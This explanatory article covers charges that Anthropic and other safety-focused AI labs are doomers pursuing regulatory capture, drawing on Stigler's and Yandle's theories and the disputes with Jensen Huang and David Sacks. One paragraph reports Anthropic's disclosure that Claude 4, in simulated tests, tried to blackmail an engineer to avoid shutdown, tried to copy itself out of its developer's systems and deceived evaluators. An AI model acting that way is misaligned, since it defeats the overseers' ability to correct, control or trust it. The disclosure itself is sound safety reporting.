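# How Anthropic and other safety-focused AI labs have answered charges of doomerism and regulatory capture

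## What do "doomer" and "regulatory capture" mean, and why are AI companies accused of both?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, is the leading example of a safety-focused AI lab, a company that builds frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) while saying that reducing their dangers is a central purpose. Since 2023, investors, scientists, rival companies and government officials have called the leaders of Anthropic and other companies that warn about AI "doomers", meaning people who frighten the public with talk of catastrophe. They have also accused the companies of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning government rules that suit them and keep competitors out. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) at first faced these accusations as much as Anthropic did, but by 2025 Anthropic had become the main target. Its best-known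 accusers were Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI.

### A company that warns about its own product

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, led the project at OpenAI to build GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. He left in December 2020 with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and a handful of others, after infighting that Big Technology (2025), a technology newsletter, described in a profile of him. They founded Anthropic in 2021. In an interview in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei said they left because they believed models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers trained them with more computing power. They also believed computing power alone would not give a model good values, so safety needed work of its own.

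Anyone who holds both beliefs has a reason to build the technology and a reason to fear it. Anthropic acts on both, and critics see a contradiction because they think a company that considered its product so dangerous would stop making it. Amodei answers that he wants a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier adopts safety practices and its competitors come under pressure to copy them. The founders also made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits.

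Those profits could be very large. Anthropic's annualized revenue was nearly $4.5 billion in July 2025, according to Big Technology, and Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that it had passed $65 billion. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the council's president, Mike Froman, told Amodei that a cynic would see the company's talk of a mission as marketing. Amodei replied that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He said it had also funded and published research into the inner workings of models, which had no commercial value for years, and had been the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which commits it to stricter precautions as its models become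 more dangerous. Other companies followed within months.

These are Amodei's own examples, and they are not equally strong. Holding back a product at that moment probably cost Anthropic a great deal, so it is hard to see as a marketing exercise. The scaling policy is now a weaker example, because Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

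### Who counts as a doomer?

In the strict sense, a doomer thinks that AI is likely to cause catastrophe and that nobody knows how to build very powerful AI safely, which implies that development should stop. The usual example is the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would probably die.

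Amodei does not share Yudkowsky's view. In his July 2023 Fortune interview, he said that things would probably "go really well", with a chance of perhaps 10% or 20% that they would go wrong. He said that bias and misinformation were already present, that models that could help someone do serious harm with biology might be a couple of years away, and that systems too autonomous to stop or control would come later. He placed extinction last and saw no reason to "freak out" about it yet. He did not define what going wrong would mean, but 10% or 20% is a very high chance for any disaster, and someone who puts it near zero may see little difference between him and Yudkowsky. The two draw different conclusions, however. Amodei thinks that companies can build the technology safely if they take enough care, and he runs a company on that basis.

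In practice, people use "doomer" much more loosely. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses it in two senses in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He first dismisses the "original AI doomer risk", the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity, as a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code and no more wants to kill anyone than a toaster does. A few paragraphs later, he says that the whole profession of AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers are "paid to be doomers". But many AI ethicists work on issues such as discrimination and privacy and have no view about extinction, and some regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

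By 2025 "doomer" had acquired another meaning. Big Technology reported that some people in Silicon Valley saw Amodei as a "control-oriented 'doomer'" who wanted to slow AI down, shape it to his liking and shut out the competition. Amodei says the label makes him "really angry". Used this way, the word is a claim about someone's motives rather than their belief about the probability of disaster, and it already includes the accusation of regulatory capture.

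### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it governs at the public's expense, for instance by keeping out rivals. The classic statement of the idea is the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler proposed that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which operates "primarily for its benefit". Many economists at the time assumed instead that governments regulate industries to protect the public.

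He listed four things that an industry might want from the state:

- direct subsidies
- control over the entry of new rivals
- measures that affect substitutes and complements (butter producers, he remarked, wish to suppress margarine)
- fixed prices

Subsidies are less attractive to an industry than they look, because they draw in new firms that claim a share. Control over entry avoids this problem, and Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will seek it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

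Stigler argued that industries can manage this in a democracy because the stakes are unequal. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth a lot of money to a few firms but cost each consumer very little. The firms therefore have a strong reason to lobby and finance politicians, while most voters have little reason to learn that the rule exists.

Later scholars have accepted much of Stigler's argument but qualified parts of it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, and that his "as a rule" claims too much, since businesses often fight regulation and lose. Within a decade of the article, Congress and the regulators were also dismantling the entry barriers in airlines and trucking that he had used as examples. Their most useful criticism is that his evidence on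 trucking has another possible explanation. Stigler found that in the 1930s, states set stricter limits on truck weight where railroads made shorter hauls, and so competed more directly with trucks. He took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. But hauls may have been shorter in densely populated states, where heavy trucks do more harm, and a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same limits. A rule can also serve an industry and the public at once, so proof that a company gains from a rule does not settle whether the rule is a bad one.

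A rule that protects the public can also hurt competition. The economist Sam Peltzman has made this point about drug regulation, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports. The Food and Drug Administration requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large, established firms can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. He says something similar about the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. An AI safety law could work the same way without anyone intending it. A thorough safety test or an outside audit costs much the same for a start-up as for a giant, so the effect on competition depends heavily on which companies the law covers.

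### Bootleggers and Baptists

The most popular image in this argument comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which Bruce Yandle published in 1983 while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Yandle had joined a government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew a good deal. More surprisingly, companies facing expensive rules did not always object, and some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

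Yandle explained this with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The laws were also easy to administer, which suited regulators. Yandle thought such arrangements work best when they address a widespread public concern. The moralists supply a respectable reason for the rule, and the firms have the money and organization to push for it, even if the two groups dislike each other and never meet.

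Yandle's theory helps explain how the same companies can face two accusations that seem incompatible. A doomer sincerely believes in the danger, while a company seeking regulatory capture only needs other people to believe in it. A critic can make both accusations together by casting the worried researchers as the Baptists and their employers as the bootleggers, or by saying that one chief executive is both. The theory covers how a rule gains supporters but not whether the Baptists are right, and a rule with selfish supporters may still be worth having.

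### The accusations of 2023

On May 16, 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He asked for a good deal of regulation, as a rush transcript of the hearing shows (Justin Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). When Senator John Kennedy demanded specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licenses. He wanted the agency to set safety standards and require models to pass tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape into the wild. He also wanted independent audits. Senator Lindsey Graham, who compared the idea to the licensing of nuclear power plants, asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business, and Altman agreed that it should.

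Altman tried to limit the proposal, telling Senator Jon Ossoff that no new law should hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. He said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as the ability to help create novel biological agents. He also said that the license was meant for much more powerful future systems and that the models available then did not call for it.

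The other witnesses differed on the remedy. Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of the industry's methods, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted strict rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not think AI needed its own agency. People could support these proposals without believing in doom. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), Altman opens with pages of benefits, from tutoring to help for people with poor sight, and says that the benefits of OpenAI's tools "vastly outweigh the risks".

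To readers of Stigler, though, a license was the textbook case of regulatory capture, because the leading firm was asking the state to decide who could enter the market. Altman's exemption for small developers answers only part of that objection, since a start-up would have outgrown it and needed a license before catching up with OpenAI. Altman told Kennedy that he himself owned no equity in OpenAI, but the company had announced a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft that January.

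Andreessen published his essay three weeks after the hearing. He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Rachel Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). The essay applies Yandle's idea to AI. In his version, the Baptists are people who truly believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from start-ups and open-source competition. He names no company in that passage, but the description closely fitted Altman's proposal.

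Andreessen goes further than Yandle did. He claims that the bootleggers win, and cites Dodd-Frank as proof, since the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 had grown much larger by 2023. He adds that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers because their universities, think tanks or activist groups pay them to attack AI. This last claim is the weakest. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gives as evidence and found a Stanford report that described many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. Andreessen's scrutiny of interests also applies to him, since his firm invests in start-ups, the companies a licensing system would burden most.

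He concedes that motives do not settle whether the risks are real, and he goes on to argue against the risks themselves. He makes the same concession about the Baptists, who he thinks give cover to the bootleggers "even when the Baptists are right". That leaves open what a government should do if the danger is real and some of the people warning about it stand to profit.

The accusation became more personal in the autumn, as the British government prepared to host an international summit on AI safety. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on X in late October that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei were lobbying on a massive scale and attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. He said that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which would be the real catastrophe. Andrew Ng, who had led the team at the Chinese company Baidu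 where Amodei got his first job in AI, made a similar charge in the *Australian Financial Review*. He said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models, and were stirring up fear of human extinction as a weapon for their lobbyists.

Hassabis replied in a CNBC interview at the time of the summit, disagreeing with most of what LeCun had said. He said AI carried several kinds of risk, including misinformation, deliberate misuse and the dangers of future systems more capable than people, and that governments should begin discussing the last kind well before such systems exist. This is a reasonable defense of the warnings, but it doesn't answer the charge of regulatory capture, because Google could still gain from a rule that hampered open-source developers even if Hassabis was right about the risks. LeCun had an interest too, since such a rule would have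 hurt Meta, which was then giving away its Llama models.

Anthropic was only one name on LeCun's list, and its public requests that summer were milder than OpenAI's. Amodei told Fortune in July that he had advised the White House and the British prime minister to leave current systems alone, plan rules for where the technology would be in two years, and improve the science of measuring harm.

Altman and Amodei moved in opposite directions over the next two years. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) described his testimony as very different from his 2023 appearance. Amodei told Big Technology that as powerful AI came closer, he wanted to speak about it "more forcefully, more publicly".

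### Three policy fights

Most of the later argument concerns three kinds of rule, the first of which is state AI law. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, and states have begun to write their own. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. Opponents of these laws want preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

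Another is export controls, the American limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad, above all to China. Amodei supports them. He argued at the Council on Foreign Relations that whoever has more chips can always train a better model, so cheaper training, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had just demonstrated, makes it more important to keep an adversary from doing the largest training runs. The controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's sales.

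The last is the treatment of open-weight models (often called "open source"), whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them. The commercial interests are clearest here, because Anthropic sells access to models whose parameters it keeps private, and a capable free model is a substitute for its product. An Nvidia spokesperson told Big Technology in 2025 that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe and less democratic. Amodei's position in 2023 was more qualified than that phrase suggests. He strongly favored open models while they were small and did not want to ban them outright, but he worried that in two or three years they might become powerful enough to be dangerous, and that no one could add safeguards after release.

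## What did Jensen Huang and Nvidia say, and how did Amodei answer?

Nvidia designs the chips that most AI companies use to train and run their models, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has customers on every side of the argument about AI's dangers. His best-known criticism of Anthropic came on June 11, 2025, at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. At a press briefing there, he took a question about Amodei's recent forecast that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. As Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario*, he answered that he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. He then attributed three beliefs to him:

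- AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it.
- AI is so expensive that nobody else should build it.
- AI is so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs, which explains why Anthropic "should be the only company building it".

Anthropic replied the same day. A spokesperson told Fortune that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI. He had called for a national transparency standard for Anthropic and other developers, so that the public and policymakers would know the models' capabilities and risks. The spokesperson added that Amodei stood by his concerns about jobs.

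### How the three beliefs compare with Amodei's record

Each of Huang's claims starts with something Amodei more or less believes but reaches a conclusion he rejects. Amodei thinks AI is dangerous enough to need special care. But his plan for making it safer, the "race to the top", depends on competitors, because it aims to get them to copy Anthropic's precautions. A transparency standard also assumes that other companies will keep building models.

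Huang was not the first to suspect Amodei of wanting control. Big Technology reports that some people at OpenAI saw his focus on safety as a way to take over that company. In July 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson made a criticism much like Huang's, saying that AI should benefit everyone and not just those who call it "too risky for anyone but themselves to develop safely". Explaining why he left OpenAI, Amodei said that a company's leaders must be trustworthy and sincere, and that anyone who works for an insincere leader is "just contributing to something bad". If he thinks this about a leading competitor, he probably does believe that AI is safer in his own company's hands. That is very different from saying that nobody else should build it, but it helps explain why people hear him that way.

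Amodei has said that AI is expensive, and he illustrated the economics to Big Technology's Alex Kantrowitz with a hypothetical example. A company spends $100 million to train a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024, but in 2024 it also spends $1 billion on the next model. That model earns $2 billion in 2025, when the company spends $10 billion on its successor. Each model earns more than it cost to train, yet the company loses $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025. If costs grow like this, few companies will be able to stay at the frontier, whether or not anyone intends that.

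Huang treated this prediction about who can build frontier models as a view about who should build them. That would have been an odd view for Anthropic, which had raised a little under $20 billion by then and was competing with Google and Meta, companies that could spend far more. Amodei's pitch to investors was that a company with less money could still compete, because Anthropic could do for $100 million what others did for $1 billion.

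Huang's claim about jobs is the loosest paraphrase. Amodei had said that half of entry-level office jobs could go, not that everyone would lose their jobs, and he used the forecast to urge lawmakers to prepare, not to argue that Anthropic should build alone. A Fortune article that August, by Lichtenberg (2025), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, also stretched the forecast. It dropped the words "entry-level" and reported that he had predicted the end of half of all white-collar jobs. Still, some of Anthropic's leaders expect something closer to what Huang described. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief scientist, told Big Technology that he saw a 50% chance of AI that could do everything knowledge workers do.

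So Huang was wrong about what Amodei had said, but a more careful critic could have made a stronger case from Amodei's actual positions. Amodei expects frontier models to keep getting more expensive, wants to keep the best chips from China, and worries about powerful models whose weights anyone can download. If costs rose as he expects and policy followed his views on chips and open weights, a few American companies, including Anthropic, would probably control the most capable AI.

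### Safety "in the open"

In Paris, Huang also said that AI was very important and that companies should advance it safely and responsibly, which to him meant working "in the open" rather than building it "in a dark room" and then assuring everyone that it was safe. The same reasoning is used in computer security, where outsiders who can examine a product often find faults that its maker missed or preferred not to mention. In July, an Nvidia spokesperson told Big Technology that thousands of start-ups and open-source developers were making AI safer, and accused Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture against them. Huang repeated the argument for openness in December 2026 in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, where he said that open models help researchers to "examine and improve AI, including its safety and security" (Huang, 2026).

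"In the open" could mean publishing what a company knows about its models' dangers, or publishing the models themselves. Anthropic publishes a good deal about the dangers. When it released Claude 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that in simulated tests the model had repeatedly tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It also reported that the model had tried to copy itself out of Anthropic's systems and had deceived evaluators when it thought they might rewrite its values. A company that wanted to work in a dark room would be unlikely to publish these findings.

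Anthropic decides what to publish and keeps its core technical methods private. When Kantrowitz asked why Claude was so good at writing code, Amodei said the company did not talk about that externally. A legal transparency standard would leave less to the company's discretion, so Anthropic's reply to Huang does answer the "dark room" remark, though it offers nothing to people who want the models themselves.

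Amodei addressed that demand in an interview with Kantrowitz published on July 30, 2025 (full transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He called the whole question of open source a "red herring" and argued that it does not work in AI as it does in ordinary software. Anyone can read a program's source code, he said, and many people's improvements add up, but a model's weights are a vast collection of numbers that don't show how it reaches its answers. He also said a free large model is not really free, because someone has to pay to run it. He added that cloud services increasingly let customers adapt closed models, and that Anthropic was looking at ways to let them inspect a model's internal activity.

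Lichtenberg presents Amodei's comment on open models as a reply to Huang's case for openness, but Kantrowitz had asked about business, specifically whether customers might drop Claude once open models were good enough. Amodei answered that he cared only whether a rival's model was better, not whether it was open. If he means this, Anthropic has little reason to lobby against open models, and Nvidia's accusation is somewhat weaker.

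There is reason to doubt this argument, however, because Amodei had used a version of it to raise money. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model called R1 at about one-fortieth of its competitors' prices, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% on a Monday. Anthropic was raising money at the time, and Amodei argued to Lightspeed, the venture capital firm leading the round, that DeepSeek did not threaten the business. Lightspeed wired $1 billion that same day. A chief executive who is raising money has a strong reason to play down open models, and most customers would notice a fortyfold difference in price.

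On safety, I think Amodei's technical point is only a partial answer, because researchers who have a model's weights can still retrain it, study its internal workings and publish what they find without the developer's approval. Researchers who rely on a company's own service can work with the model only as long as the company allows it.

The drawback of publishing a model's weights is that everyone else gets them too. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* points out that anyone willing to rent the computing power can download leading Chinese open models with their safeguards removed. Criminals can use these versions, and so can security researchers looking for weaknesses. Publishing a model therefore makes it easier to inspect but impossible to withdraw. For a model that cannot do much harm, this is a worthwhile trade-off, and Huang is probably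 right. Since 2023, Amodei has been concerned about later models that could do a great deal of harm, and Huang did not address those in his remarks in Paris.

### Amodei's interview with Big Technology

Kantrowitz told Amodei that Huang accused him of thinking only he can build AI safely and therefore wanting to control the industry. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He said Anthropic's responsible scaling policy had helped people inside rival companies, who could now tell their bosses that Anthropic already had one. Anthropic had also published its research on the inner workings of models, its method of training a model on written principles, and its tests for dangerous capabilities, he added, even though some of this work had turned out to be commercially useful.

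This is good evidence against what Huang said in Paris, because a company that wanted to be the only builder would not help its rivals with safety. It is weaker evidence against what Nvidia said in July, which was about lobbying. A company can share its safety methods freely and still prefer laws that burden its competitors more than itself. To answer that accusation, Amodei would have had to show whom the rules Anthropic was asking for would burden, but in the interview he mostly defended his motives.

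The most personal part of that defense concerned Amodei's father, who died in 2006 after a long illness. Amodei said that within three or four years of the death, the cure rate for the disease rose from 50% to roughly 95%. He had gone to Princeton to study theoretical physics, and the death helped persuade him to move to biology. He later turned to AI because he had come to think biology was too complex for human researchers to handle. He said his father's death was why he got so angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down, since he knew how much harm a delay of a few years could do.

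Amodei also claimed that he and Anthropic had often described AI's benefits better than "some of the people who call themselves optimists or accelerationists" had. He cited "Machines of Loving Grace", his essay on how AI could improve billions of lives. He said that some people who cheer for acceleration on Twitter did not seem to care about those benefits and had no moral credibility when they called him a doomer.

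This history is strong evidence against the label, because it makes it hard to believe that Amodei is indifferent to medical progress or wants to hold it back for its own sake. But Huang's complaint was about control, and a person can want cures as soon as possible while also wanting his own company to deliver them. Amodei's sincerity does not settle the matter, because a sincere person can profit from the rules he supports, as Yandle's theory allows.

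Amodei then tried to separate himself from the real doomers. He said he had looked at the arguments of people who claimed to know that nobody could build AI safely, and he called those arguments "gobbledygook". He accepted that AI might endanger humanity as a whole, but he rejected the idea that anyone could prove logically that AI could not be made safe.

Amodei made his opponents' position easier to dismiss than it is. Yudkowsky's 2023 warning, for example, was about building superhuman AI under anything like the conditions of the time, and it did not depend on a proof that safety was impossible. Amodei had taken a similar view earlier in the same interview, saying that if much more powerful models arrived and developers had only the safety techniques of 2025, he would be telling everyone to stop building them. He did not expect this, because he thought developers had got better at controlling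 each new model, and he described the work as a series of steps with stricter testing at each one. He said he was warning about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down". The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether safety research is keeping up with the technology, and Amodei said he worried that it might not be.

He was just as critical of opponents of regulation. He said people sitting on $20 trillion of capital had "dollar signs" in their eyes when they argued against any regulation for ten years and accused anyone who worried about safety of wanting control. He called those accusations ad hominem attacks, but his remark about dollar signs is one too. He ended by asking for more people willing to go against their own interest, a reasonable standard that neither company meets especially well.

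### What each company stood to gain

In 2025, the interests of Nvidia and Anthropic conflicted most clearly over export controls. Amodei had called for limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Big Technology describes Huang's criticism as a response to that call, although Huang made it while answering a question about the jobs forecast. Anthropic had also supported "strong and balanced export controls" in a public submission, saying they would help secure America's lead and let the values of freedom and democracy shape AI.

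Amodei also argued in the interview that AI development is a race, so if one company slows down, its competitors and America's adversaries will carry on. He did not think China would listen if he asked it to stop, which was one reason he considered export controls a better measure. On this view, the controls matter even to someone who mainly cares about safety, because they can restrain a competitor that nobody can persuade.

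By late July 2025, Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, had won a rollback of some of the controls that Amodei favored. Each company was asking the government for the policy that suited its business. Amodei can fairly say that his position hurt Anthropic, since officials were annoyed with the company and Nvidia is one of its major suppliers. But the policy was not against Anthropic's interest, so we can learn little about the company's motives from its support. Whether the policy amounts to regulatory capture depends on how much the public gains from it.

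Anthropic had also relaxed its concern about authoritarian governments when it needed money. Big Technology reported that the company was seeking up to $5 billion in July 2025, with possible investors including Gulf states it had once seemed eager to avoid. In an internal message that Wired obtained, Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He argued that the money would help Anthropic stay at the frontier. This is consistent with his view that a safety-focused lab has to be at the frontier to influence anyone, but the same reasoning could justify almost any commercial decision.

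The two companies' interests in open models are just as opposed. In Stigler's terms, an open model is a substitute for Claude and a complement to Nvidia's chips, because everyone who downloads one needs hardware to run it. Nvidia has since invested heavily in open models. Sarah Guo, an investor who had campaigned for Huang's return, says in her November 2026 column *Nvidia was right to bring back Jensen Huang, writes Sarah Guo* that the company plans to spend about $26 billion on them over five years. It also owns Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish them. Nvidia's warnings about "regulatory capture against open source" therefore concern a threat to its own business.

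### Huang in 2026

In July 2026 Huang returned to the subject in an Axios interview, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*. He said it was "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He saw a greater danger in scaring workers and companies away from using AI. He wanted policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and to avoid restricting AI because of scenarios that had not happened. He said some companies hoped the government would create regulations "to their advantage".

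Huang named nobody, but Axios took the remarks as an implicit challenge to chief executives who stress catastrophic risks. It noted that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both urged Washington to take those risks seriously, were major customers of Nvidia. The accusation was milder than the one in Paris and is easier to defend, because most companies, including Nvidia, hope for regulations that suit them.

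The rest of his case had improved little. His figure of "half of American jobs" was again far higher than Amodei's forecast. His objection to acting on scenarios that have not happened would rule out almost any precaution against a new danger, since precautions have to be taken before the harm occurs.

That same week, a dispute over a Chinese open model drew in both companies. According to Axios, the White House's top science official accused the start-up Moonshot AI of building its Kimi model by distillation, or training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. He said Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips to do it.

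Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. American officials suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips to China and say that Alice Huang had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and China has denied the claims about her. Jensen Huang told senators that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

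Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after the White House intervened, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), an NPR report. Vice President JD Vance had telephoned the board to urge his return. In *Jensen Huang should never have been too big to fail at Nvidia*, the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee quotes President Trump calling his own intervention "very important" and notes that Trump has a personal investment in the company. Huang testified that he did not know about the investment and did not think Trump expected anything in return. Even so, Nvidia is poorly placed to accuse others of seeking government favors when its chief executive got his job back with the White House's help.

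As of early December 2026, Huang is again Nvidia's chief executive, and Congress is still investigating. At a Senate hearing on December 3, senators from both parties pressed him on the issue that had divided him from Amodei. They reminded him that he had told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia's general counsel had already put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Huang said he could not recall when he learned of it.

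Huang now takes a different view of whether Nvidia's chips are being smuggled. He told the committee's chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations, but a person familiar with the matter told NPR that the company was not a target.

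Nvidia's policy has also changed since 2025, when it was winning rollbacks of export controls. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the company now requires cloud providers outside the United States to use software that verifies where its chips are. Nvidia also says it trusts Congress and the administration to set "appropriate limits" on which chips go to countries of concern and in what quantities. Its position still differs from Anthropic's, though. Huang told the Senate that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, which is an argument for selling abroad. The smuggling supports Amodei's claim that China badly wants these chips, but it also suggests that the controls he favors are hard to enforce.

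Huang still defends open models. In a statement to House lawmakers on December 1, he wrote that the freedom to build with AI should not be "limited to a handful of companies". According to Tom's Hardware, he probably meant OpenAI and Anthropic. He also said that open and closed models alike need "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", which Amodei could accept. His argument against limiting AI to a few companies is better than the one he made in Paris because it does not depend on what Amodei believes, since a few companies could end up controlling the most capable AI without planning to.

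## What did David Sacks charge in October 2025, and what did Anthropic reply?

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, a charge much like Nvidia's. Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a job the press called "AI czar". Anthropic wanted Congress to pass a national standard for AI, and Sacks had a large say in what the White House would accept. Amodei published a long reply a week later.

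### From the podcast to the post

Sacks had distrusted Anthropic's warnings for months. On May 31, he discussed Amodei's forecast of lost office jobs on the podcast he co-hosts, in All-In's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside* (2025). Freedom Bunker, a partisan website, later reprinted his remarks. He said Anthropic had "a pattern of trying to grab headlines" by putting legitimate concerns in their most sensational form, and gave its earlier warnings about biological weapons as another example. He called both an AI that escapes human control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but said there was "simply no evidence" for this level of alarm. He attributed the company's behavior to "an agenda here that people should be concerned about".

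At about the same time, Sacks wrote on X that effective altruism's billionaires were running an "influence operation" to bring about "Global AI Governance". Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded a lot of work on AI safety. Sacks's accusation differs from regulatory capture, since the main beneficiaries would be governments and international bodies, not Anthropic.

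The White House also had a more practical grievance. On May 30, Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, reported for Semafor that Anthropic had irked White House officials by lobbying members of Congress to vote against a bill containing the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In August, Sacks returned to the subject of AI fears in a widely read post on X. *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) summarized his view that the fears were misguided, that people remained in control and that worries about jobs were overhyped.

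California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 at the end of September. On October 13, Anthropic's policy head, Jack Clark, published *Import AI 431* (2025), an issue of his newsletter containing a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. In the talk, he called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was "deeply afraid".

Sacks replied to Clark on X the next day, in a post reported by Bloomberg (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

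Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some. On X, he wrote that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard.

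On October 15, Bloomberg published a column by Dave Lee, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025). Sacks, apparently in response, wrote that "nothing could be further from the truth" and pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use. He said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration" as its "government affairs and media strategy".

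Other officials took his side. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts and argued that the AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence. He accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

### Reid Hoffman's defense

Anthropic's most prominent defender was Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys". He said Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were trying to deploy AI safely and for society's benefit, while some other labs clearly disregarded safety. His example, bots that "sometimes go full-fascist", probably referred to Elon Musk's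 company xAI. Hoffman also disclosed that Greylock had invested in Anthropic.

Reid Hoffman posted his support for Anthropic on October 20, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks called him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" and said his support told people all they needed to know. Elon Musk added, "Indeed." Hoffman replied that Sacks clearly had not read the post, and offered to talk when Sacks was ready for "a professional conversation".

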